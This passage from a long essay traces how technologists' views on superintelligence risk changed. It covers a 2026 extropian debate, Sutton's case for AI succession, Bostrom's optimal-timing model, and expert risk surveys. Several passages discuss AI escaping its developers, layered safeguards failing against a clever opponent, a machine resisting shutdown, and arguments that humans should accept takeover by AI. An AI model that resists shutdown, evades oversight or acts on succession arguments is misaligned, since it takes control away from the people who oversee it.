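Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the best-known alternative to both hope and dread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being a separate species with its own plans. Some readers took the title to mean they expected little from AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they answered that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

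In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out a fuller position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They ask how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They place many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics among those who take only the power seriously, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Others see the obstacles and want to preserve existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and to reform the institutions.

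Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, while a sceptic may reply that AI can speed up drug discovery but that testing drugs on patients still takes years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay, and ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" in 1998 with similar delays in mind.

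Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but think most tests of this are misleading. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these researchers see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. However, much AI research consists of checkable tasks, such as making a program run faster, so AI could speed up its own development considerably before it can write a good paper.

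They want a range of defences against the risks, of which aligning the machines is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. This makes sense if powerful models will be widely available, because then somebody will misuse one or fail to align it. But the obstacles they describe mostly restrain people and companies that follow rules. Clinical trials delay a company that wants to sell a drug, but an agent that has escaped from its developers does not need a regulator's approval. How much resilience protects against such an agent depends on how much stronger it is than the people and machines defending against it, a question Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

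## Who stayed enthusiastic, and who moved back?

Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg heard the arguments against superintelligence as early as almost anyone, and none of them came to agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people should stop building it. On 9 January 2026 the four debated the question online, without a moderator, at an event organised by Vita-More's Human+ AI Project.

There are two written accounts of the recording. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is longer but unsigned, and its quotations may not be exact. The accounts agree on each speaker's general position.

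### Four extropians meet again

More argued, much as he had against Bill Joy in 2000, that blocking AGI would cost lives, since AGI might cure ageing. He also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent people from developing AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat. He found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. He asked why many AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against people, when some might settle for a good enough result instead of the best possible one and others might make trade-offs.

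Yudkowsky replied that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would treat you much as a machine with one objective would. He said that Bill Gates wants many things but won't give you personally a billion dollars. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that complicated goals will make a machine kind, but a weaker one to More, who was imagining many machines that might hold one another back. Still, those machines would protect people only if they had some reason to, and they could protect themselves from each other without protecting people.

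More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He said they were running out of good training data and hadn't done anything truly novel. The second claim is no longer true, since they have now proved important theorems. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he is also sceptical that they will solve ageing soon, and expects regulation and culture to slow their adoption. These doubts weaken his argument about deaths, because if today's AI is not about to cure ageing, pausing it for a few years would lead to few of the deaths he wants to prevent.

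Sandberg thought the risks were real but that people could make AI approximately safe by combining several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past four safeguards, and each one stops nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. But with a thousand attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is almost 10%. A clever opponent could also look for a single trick that defeats all four. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could add enough layers.

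Sandberg distinguished threats such as nuclear weapons, which need control from above, from those such as computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check. He thought AI might fall somewhere between the two. He was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about losing control of AI. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it produced humans, who care about much else, and AI might likewise develop richer values than its designers intended. People are glad that evolution turned out this way, but they are the successors in this comparison. With AI, they would be in the position of whatever came before.

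Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to machines' preferences instead of only restraining them. On her project's page, she objects that the paperclip maximiser thought experiment assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback, oversight and adaptive design that shape real systems. She accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possible outcome as inevitable. One of the alternatives she lists, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, comes from Stuart Russell's work on machines that are unsure what people want. Russell nevertheless signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, so someone can believe that such designs might work without believing that companies will use them in time.

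When Vita-More asked what to do about a country that broke an agreement not to build AI, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they feared AI more than nuclear war. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people assume, but noted that AI is harder to monitor than uranium enrichment because it is getting smaller and more efficient.

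Yudkowsky was more receptive to another old transhumanist hope, augmenting human brains. Mindplex describes him as sceptical of the idea, but Stellar Moments quotes him as having "some hope" for it, which fits his published views better. (He may have been sceptical only about merging with AI.) He suggested that a hundred very cautious human uploads could modify one of themselves, check the result, and slowly work towards superintelligence. He thought people could tell whether a person who became cleverer was still friendly, whereas an AI saying the right things while it is weak is little evidence that it is friendly.

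He told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems right for Sandberg and mostly right for Vita-More, although she gives more moral weight to machines' preferences. It seems less true of More, who distrusts the governments that would enforce a ban and whose objection to relinquishment in 2000 was partly moral.

### Merger, descendants and successors

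Ray Kurzweil, who opened the event, has hardly changed his forecasts in twenty years. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence by merging with machines. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, saying that its criterion was too vague, that companies or countries that agreed to pause might fall behind those that did not, and that AI offered enormous benefits in medicine, education and energy.

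Kurzweil has long taken the danger seriously, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly about facts, including whether a pause could work and whether people will merge with machines soon enough. His own dates fit poorly with a timely merger, because he expects machines to reach human level before tiny robots connect human brains to computers in the 2030s. In January he predicted that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not anyone can prove it. He may well be right, but people can do that without knowing what the AI will do.

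Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debates of 2008 and 2011, thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. He argued in several essays in 2023 that our descendants will differ from us greatly even if nobody builds AI. Modern values would shock most people's distant ancestors, and the values of people in a thousand years would probably shock us. Few people conclude that we should control our great-grandchildren's minds to prevent this. Hanson sees AIs as descendants too, since people make them, train them on human culture and give them roles in human society. He asks why we should find changes intolerable in artificial descendants if we accept them in biological ones.

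This is a good challenge to anyone who wants today's values to last forever, but a weaker one to people who fear that AI will kill them, because great-grandchildren with strange values don't usually kill their great-grandparents. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky about the far future is over values, but he also disagrees about the facts of the danger to people now alive. He still doubts that a single AI will suddenly outgrow all the others, and he expects laws and property rights to keep protecting people once they are no longer the most capable minds. He has also proposed making developers legally liable for harm and requiring them to carry insurance.

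Richard Sutton goes further. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, for which he shared the 2024 Turing Award. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" he said that people should prepare for AI to take over from humanity and should not resist it. He set out his reasoning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

- Nobody runs the world, and humanity has no agreed view of what should happen.
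- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that machines will inevitably succeed humans, and that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. He considers AI part of a history in which the universe produced stars, then planets, then life, and now beings that other beings design. Like Hans Moravec, he sees this as an achievement.

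Even if all four of Sutton's premises are true, they don't show that anyone should welcome succession. Death has been inevitable too, and many enthusiasts became interested in AI because they refused to accept it. His argument also doesn't establish when succession will happen or what the successors will be like. Someone happy to hand the universe to clever and curious minds might not want to hand it to I. J. Good's unconscious machines. Sutton dislikes central control of AI for much the same reasons he dislikes central control of people, so he also distrusts governments. But his deepest disagreement with the worriers is about values.

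### Thiel turns against the people he funded

Peter Thiel, whose donations kept the Singularity Institute going for years, now considers fear of AI more dangerous than AI itself. At the Oxford Union in January 2023, he attacked a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom considered whether some future technology might destroy civilisation unless the world had very effective policing and global governance. In June 2025, Thiel told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and the need to regulate science. In lectures that autumn, according to recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*, he described a modern Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

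Thiel's political argument doesn't depend on his unusual theology. Frightened people will accept powers that they would otherwise refuse, and a world government would leave nobody outside to resist it or show that another system works better. If it became a tyranny, it might last forever, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, since that includes a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow. Still, an agreement to monitor large collections of chips is far less than a world government. Thiel would need to show that such an agreement is likely to lead to one, and that this danger is greater than the danger from AI.

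He also disputes the facts, telling Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s. He worries that society would stagnate without it. It is less clear how much his own views have changed, since he never publicly endorsed the institute's specific beliefs. The institute still hoped to build a superintelligence itself when he began donating, so its views may have changed more than his.

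Mark Miller, a computer scientist and senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, has a more specific worry about governments. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, which announces a four-hour conversation between Miller and Yudkowsky, describes the two as sharing similar long-term goals but reaching opposite conclusions. Miller argues that an international pause would make a single superintelligence more likely to dominate the world, which he sees as the greatest danger. Presumably a secret project would have fewer rivals to restrain it if everyone else obeyed the pause.

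### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser and now runs a large venture capital firm, had never gone through a cautious period. In June 2023 he argued that AI is mathematics and code, does not want anything, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, he repeated the old argument that people would die if AI were slowed down, and added that deaths it could have prevented were a form of murder. His claim that AI does not want anything is a factual one, but in Steve Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists being switched off without being alive.

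Parts of the manifesto read like an Extropian document. Andreessen trusts markets to solve problems that central planners can't, and his list of heroes includes Kurzweil and the economists Friedrich Hayek and Julian Simon. He also lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology. His firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if governments leave them alone.

His list of heroes begins with "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc", to a message Verdon posted on Twitter in May 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism. The movement's founders argue from physics that matter tends to organise itself into systems that are good at capturing and using up energy, such as life, markets and intelligence. They conclude that civilisation should keep growing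 and use as much energy as it can. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, since a tendency in nature can be bad for the people it affects. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical account, describes the movement's core belief as the view that pushing technology forward, whatever the consequences, is the only ethical choice.

Older extropians noticed that effective accelerationism resembled their own ideas. Verdon named his computing company Extropic. The writer Giulio Prisco, who discovered extropy in the 1990s, welcomed the movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. In October 2024, More wrote an essay about what he called its unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism, which he describes in Lifeboat Foundation's *Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs?*.

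Most Extropians wanted to live long enough to enjoy the future themselves, but the e/acc founders wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, and contrasted themselves with transhumanists on this point. Some of their followers just like new technology and expect it to improve people's lives, while others would accept being replaced. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira questioned a well-known accelerationist who saw a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and was fine with it. Both kinds of accelerationist distrust regulators, but those who expect AI to serve people disagree with the worriers about facts, while those who would accept replacement disagree with them about values.

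Many accelerationists and effective altruists hope for a vast technological civilisation, and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls the two movements' visions of the future more or less identical. But they disagree about whether hurrying would destroy that future, a question that anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence this decade has to settle. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a compromise he called "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, which is close to what Bostrom had recommended in 2002.

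### Bostrom worries about too much caution

Bostrom is the hardest to place. In November 2023 he told Florence Read of the website UnHerd that he had begun to worry that fear of AI might go too far. He still thought it unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, that AI would become so stigmatised that nobody ever developed superintelligence. He said this would be tragic, because he thought every path to a really great future led through superintelligence. But he also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that they should be somewhat more concerned.

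*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, judged that most of what Bostrom said was not new, though some readers saw it as a change of heart. He had never wanted people to give up superintelligence permanently, but he now believed they might.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that everything goes well and asked what people would then do. If machines did all the work, people could still fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. But a pill might replace exercise, and a machine might be the better parent, so many leisure activities would lose their point too. The Decoder summarised the worry as whether such a life might be "rather hollow". Bostrom answered that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves as players do in a game, and ties to other people and traditions. He did not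 claim that a good outcome was likely, but making one sound attractive also makes the risk of pursuing it sound more worthwhile.

He took up that risk directly two years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, instead of never, then gives people a longer life on average if

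(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

### How long should people wait?

People can also build superintelligence later, when it might be safer. Bostrom therefore works out the average number of years that people have left if they launch it after *t* years:

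(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) × 40 + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years. The risk of disaster is *p* today and falls at the rate *r* as safety research advances.

Suppose the remaining risk falls by a tenth every year. Waiting one more year kills about 2.5% of people, who then miss the launch. If the risk is 50%, the year removes about five percentage points of it, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year removes less than two points, and the deaths outweigh the gain. These are some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates:

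| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the optimal delay is longest when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. When research is fast, a short delay is enough, and when it is very slow, most people would die before the delay did much good. If the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the optimal choice is never to launch, so someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept Bostrom's whole method and still want a ban.

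The answers would be very different if future people counted as well. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a wait of about eight months. But someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has no reason to launch early to save people from ageing, since new people replace those who die. For that person, the only drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best wait for the same AI risk would be about 29 years, by which time the risk would be just under 1%. Bostrom can therefore hold the same view of the danger here as in "Astronomical Waste", which favoured caution because it counted future people.

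Bostrom's results also depend on how people value their own future. In the basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. Adding the assumption that life after the launch is twice as good brings the wait back to zero, and adding a moderate unwillingness to gamble with their lives raises it to 4.4 years. Bostrom says that such adjustments don't overturn the basic result. That is true when safety research is fast, but when it is slow, almost none of the model's recommendations are stable.

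Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a machine capable of AGI, because they can then test the machine itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires the machine to stay under control while its developers study it, which OpenAI's escaped agents show is not guaranteed, and a developer willing to stop when going ahead is most profitable. Bostrom would prefer the leading company to use up its lead on safety, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months long.

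Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses because they might drive AI development underground or into the military, require a powerful system of control, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. His caution about governments is closer to More's and Thiel's than it used to be, but he doesn't share Thiel's contempt for people who fear extinction. He is also open to some international agreements, and thinks the United States and China might usefully suspend large training runs for a limited time.

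### Whose lives, and whose decision?

The paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wrote that Bostrom had been one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. He accused Bostrom of recommending haste while leaving himself a way to deny it, by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Commenting on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. Many want their children to be happy and the world not to end, but the model gives the world's survival no value beyond the lives of people already in it. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality.

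Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this moral view was correct or the one he would endorse overall. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated view, and so was worth examining separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. One of his defenders cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. (Far more of them did when the researchers told them to assume that the future would otherwise be extremely good.)

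Bostrom's defence is fair as philosophy, but the paper is less careful than his replies. It says without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". The version on his website says it "becomes clear" that an early superintelligence would raise life expectancy, while the copy posted for discussion says only that this "becomes plausible". In a May 2026 *Wired* interview, quoted in Christian's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that some of the doomers' arguments had "irked" him. His emphasis seems to have changed because those arguments irritate him and he fears a permanent ban, but he has not said that superintelligence is safe.

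Häggström also complained that Bostrom wrote nothing about consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström thought requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, since it would amount to a ban, and asked instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that people can study the consequences of a choice without first settling who should make it. He added that the people who make it will probably not be those with the best right to do so.

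## Did minds change, or did different people come to be heard?

Technologists as a group sound more worried about superintelligence than they did in 1998, but that doesn't mean many of them changed their minds. A group can come to sound more worried in at least four ways, and this history has examples of all four.

Some people changed their minds, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio, who each published one view and later a different one. But someone who announces a fear may have had it for years. Douglas Hofstadter's gloomy 2023 interview, for example, was partly a disclosure, because he had long said much the same in private. Groups also change by replacement, as people with one view leave and people with another arrive. Finally, members who were worried all along may start to get more attention, which is amplification. Far more people read Nick Bostrom's warnings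 in his 2014 bestseller than had read them on a mailing list in 1999.

Each explanation needs different evidence. A historian needs two dated statements from the same person to show a conversion. Disclosure would show up in old letters or anonymous polls gloomier than what the same people were saying in public at the time. Replacement requires a record of who belonged to the group and when. Testing for amplification would mean comparing the people journalists quote and donors fund with everyone else in the field.

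A change in the average estimate doesn't show whether people changed their minds or different people came to be heard. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 90 put the chance of disaster at 2% and ten put it at 30%. Over the next decade, 30 of those at 2% retire and 100 newcomers arrive, 60 of them at 2% and 40 at 30%. The average rises from 4.8% to about 10%, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

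| | Estimate | Number at the start | Number ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm researchers | 2% | 90 | 120 |
| Worried researchers | 30% | 10 | 50 |
| Average of all estimates | | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| Median estimate | | 2% | 2% |

The average more than doubles, but the median (the estimate of the person in the middle) doesn't change, so it can miss a growing minority. A journalist who interviewed five people from each side would get an average of 16%. Even if everybody became calmer, with the calm researchers ending the decade at 1% and the worried ones at 25%, the overall average would still rise, to 8.1%.

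### Polls of conferences and societies

Worry among specialists is older than any of the movements in this history. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote his brief account in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie did not say how many people answered, but the poll suggests that a good many computer scientists were already worried sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

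In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal survey about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median was also 5% for nanotechnological weapons, but 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% for a nanotechnological accident, so this audience had already lost much of its fear of grey goo. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%. The respondents had come to Oxford to talk about catastrophes, and the report gives neither their number nor the response rate. It also omits blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

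The next year, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported a survey of 21 people who wanted to build general AI. They responded on paper and not anonymously at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington, and the response rate is unknown. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. Imagining $100 billion of extra funding (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typo) changed the dates by only a few years. The dates show how soon these builders expected to succeed, but not whether they had become more worried.

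Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) responded. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

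| Group | Answers | Response rate | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The AGI enthusiasts were the most worried group, which is consistent with how many company founders feared what they were building. They also gave an "extremely good" outcome a 28% chance, higher than the philosophers or the most cited authors did.

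The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. Two-thirds of the answers came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. If everyone invited had answered, and the missing people in each group had agreed with those who replied, the average would have been about 12%. That assumption is doubtful, because people who think the question silly are less likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 other non-respondents for an answer and got three, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views.

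### Three surveys with the same question

The best series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which puts nearly identical questions each time to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average for 2016 comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

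| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average for "extremely bad" | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The average probability that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome rose between 2016 and 2022, largely because of a pessimistic minority. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) found that the share of respondents who put the probability at 50% or more grew from 3% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put it at zero.

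The 2023 fall in the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome is more surprising. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and the next one ran in October 2023, after Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had announced their change of mind. In those fourteen months, the year by which researchers forecast an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Like Hinton and Bengio, the researchers who answered had come to expect powerful machines sooner, but as a group they had not become more pessimistic about what the machines would do.

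Respondents were also split on how fast AI should progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster, so the growing support for safety research doesn't amount to a demand to slow down. That support is also hard to compare over time, because respondents say whether safety research should get more priority than it currently does. Safety research had much more money in 2023 than in 2016, so the same answer in 2023 implied support for a higher level of priority.

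These forecasts are now best read as a record of opinion. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems, but it is already proving theorems. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

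### Who refused to answer?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much refusals like this could skew the results. Roughly 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share might be only 20%. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried. If 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the others answered, six of the 14 respondents, or 43%, would be worried.

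AI Impacts has good reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and it paid people to take part. According to its *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have left in disgust at the questions about extinction. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These checks make it unlikely that activists produced the median. They are weaker evidence about the average, which a small number of very worried people can raise.

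### Why the surveys don't form one series

The surveys asked different people about different things, so putting all these numbers on one chart would create misleading trends. The medians would show specialists giving disaster a 5% chance in 2008, 2016, 2022 and 2023, as if their views hadn't changed in fifteen years. The averages would start at 18% in 2012–13 and halve by 2016, as if worry had fallen sharply.

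Respondents to the 2008 survey estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone before 2100, which is small if such AI is unlikely to arrive by then. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that very capable machines would exist, and set no deadline. Someone who thinks the machines have a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 10% chance of killing everyone by then if they do arrive, would answer 5% to the 2008 question and at least 10% to the AI Impacts question.

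"Extremely bad" is also vague. Müller and Bostrom explained it as an existential catastrophe, which for Bostrom need not mean extinction. AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example and left respondents to think of others. In 2022 it also asked some respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median estimate was 5%. It asked others whether this would happen because people failed to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The gap may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, but it shows that a five-point difference means little.

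Who is asked can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard, using nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which professional-grade amateur forecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. In the same research, members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events.

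Forecasts of dates have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" across three surveys. But the dates it lists are about mid-century, then 2061, then 2047, so the estimates got later before they got earlier. The first and last surveys also covered different populations and used different definitions of the machines.

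### Asking the same people twice

A survey can show whether people changed their minds only if it asks the same people again. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. This group's date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Over the same three years, the forecasts of the two full samples, made up mostly of different people, moved only from 2058 to 2060. With only 49 people, the change could easily be chance, but it shows how a stable overall forecast might hide changes in individual views.

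Zhang and colleagues did not track how individuals' answers changed on the question of danger. They combined returning respondents with new ones and reported a median of 2% for "extremely bad". AI Impacts planned a further comparison in 2022 and gave people who had taken an earlier survey the same questions again, but its headline results compare whole samples. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel of experts whom it questions repeatedly. If the panel runs for long enough, it could show whether particular experts become more afraid after particular events, but it began too late to explain the changes of 2002 or 2023.

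Without such data, the growth of the field makes replacement hard to rule out. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Paper counts don't directly measure the number of researchers, but a field can't grow that fast without many newcomers. If the newcomers had brought the fear with them, junior researchers should be clearly more worried than senior ones. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. This is evidence against the simple explanation that worried young researchers replaced calm older ones, although both groups could have shifted together.

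### A quarter of a million emails

For the Extropians, a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages from the original list and its successor is a better source than any survey. Readers can follow a discussion, find everything one author wrote, or look for messages on similar subjects. *A double feature on the Extropians* established that the arguments were there in 1996, but not how many members accepted them.

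A researcher could test whether minds changed by comparing what the same authors wrote about superintelligence in two periods, say 1996–99 and 2004–07. Assistants would read a random selection of each author's messages with the names and dates removed. Hiding the names matters because a reader who knows what Yudkowsky came to believe may see hints of it in what he wrote at eighteen. For each message, the assistants would record whether the author wanted superintelligence sooner, later or never, how likely the author thought disaster was, and what reasons the author gave. Two people would code each message separately to check that they agreed.

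If the same authors became more cautious, that would be conversion. If the list became more cautious only when the researcher included people who joined later, that would be replacement. If the same few worried authors started to get more replies, or other members started quoting them, that would be amplification. The archive could not reveal fears that members kept to themselves.

The researcher should count people instead of messages, because a few prolific authors could swamp the rest. Keyword searches would also mislead, because "Friendly AI" and "existential risk" became common only after 2000, and a search for them would miss most of the December 1998 argument about both ideas. Some authors whose views changed spent more of their time on SL4 and later LessWrong, so the study would have to follow them there. Otherwise the Extropians list might appear to have stayed enthusiastic only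 because the worried members had moved. Even a careful study would miss members who read the list but never posted.

### The converts everyone remembers

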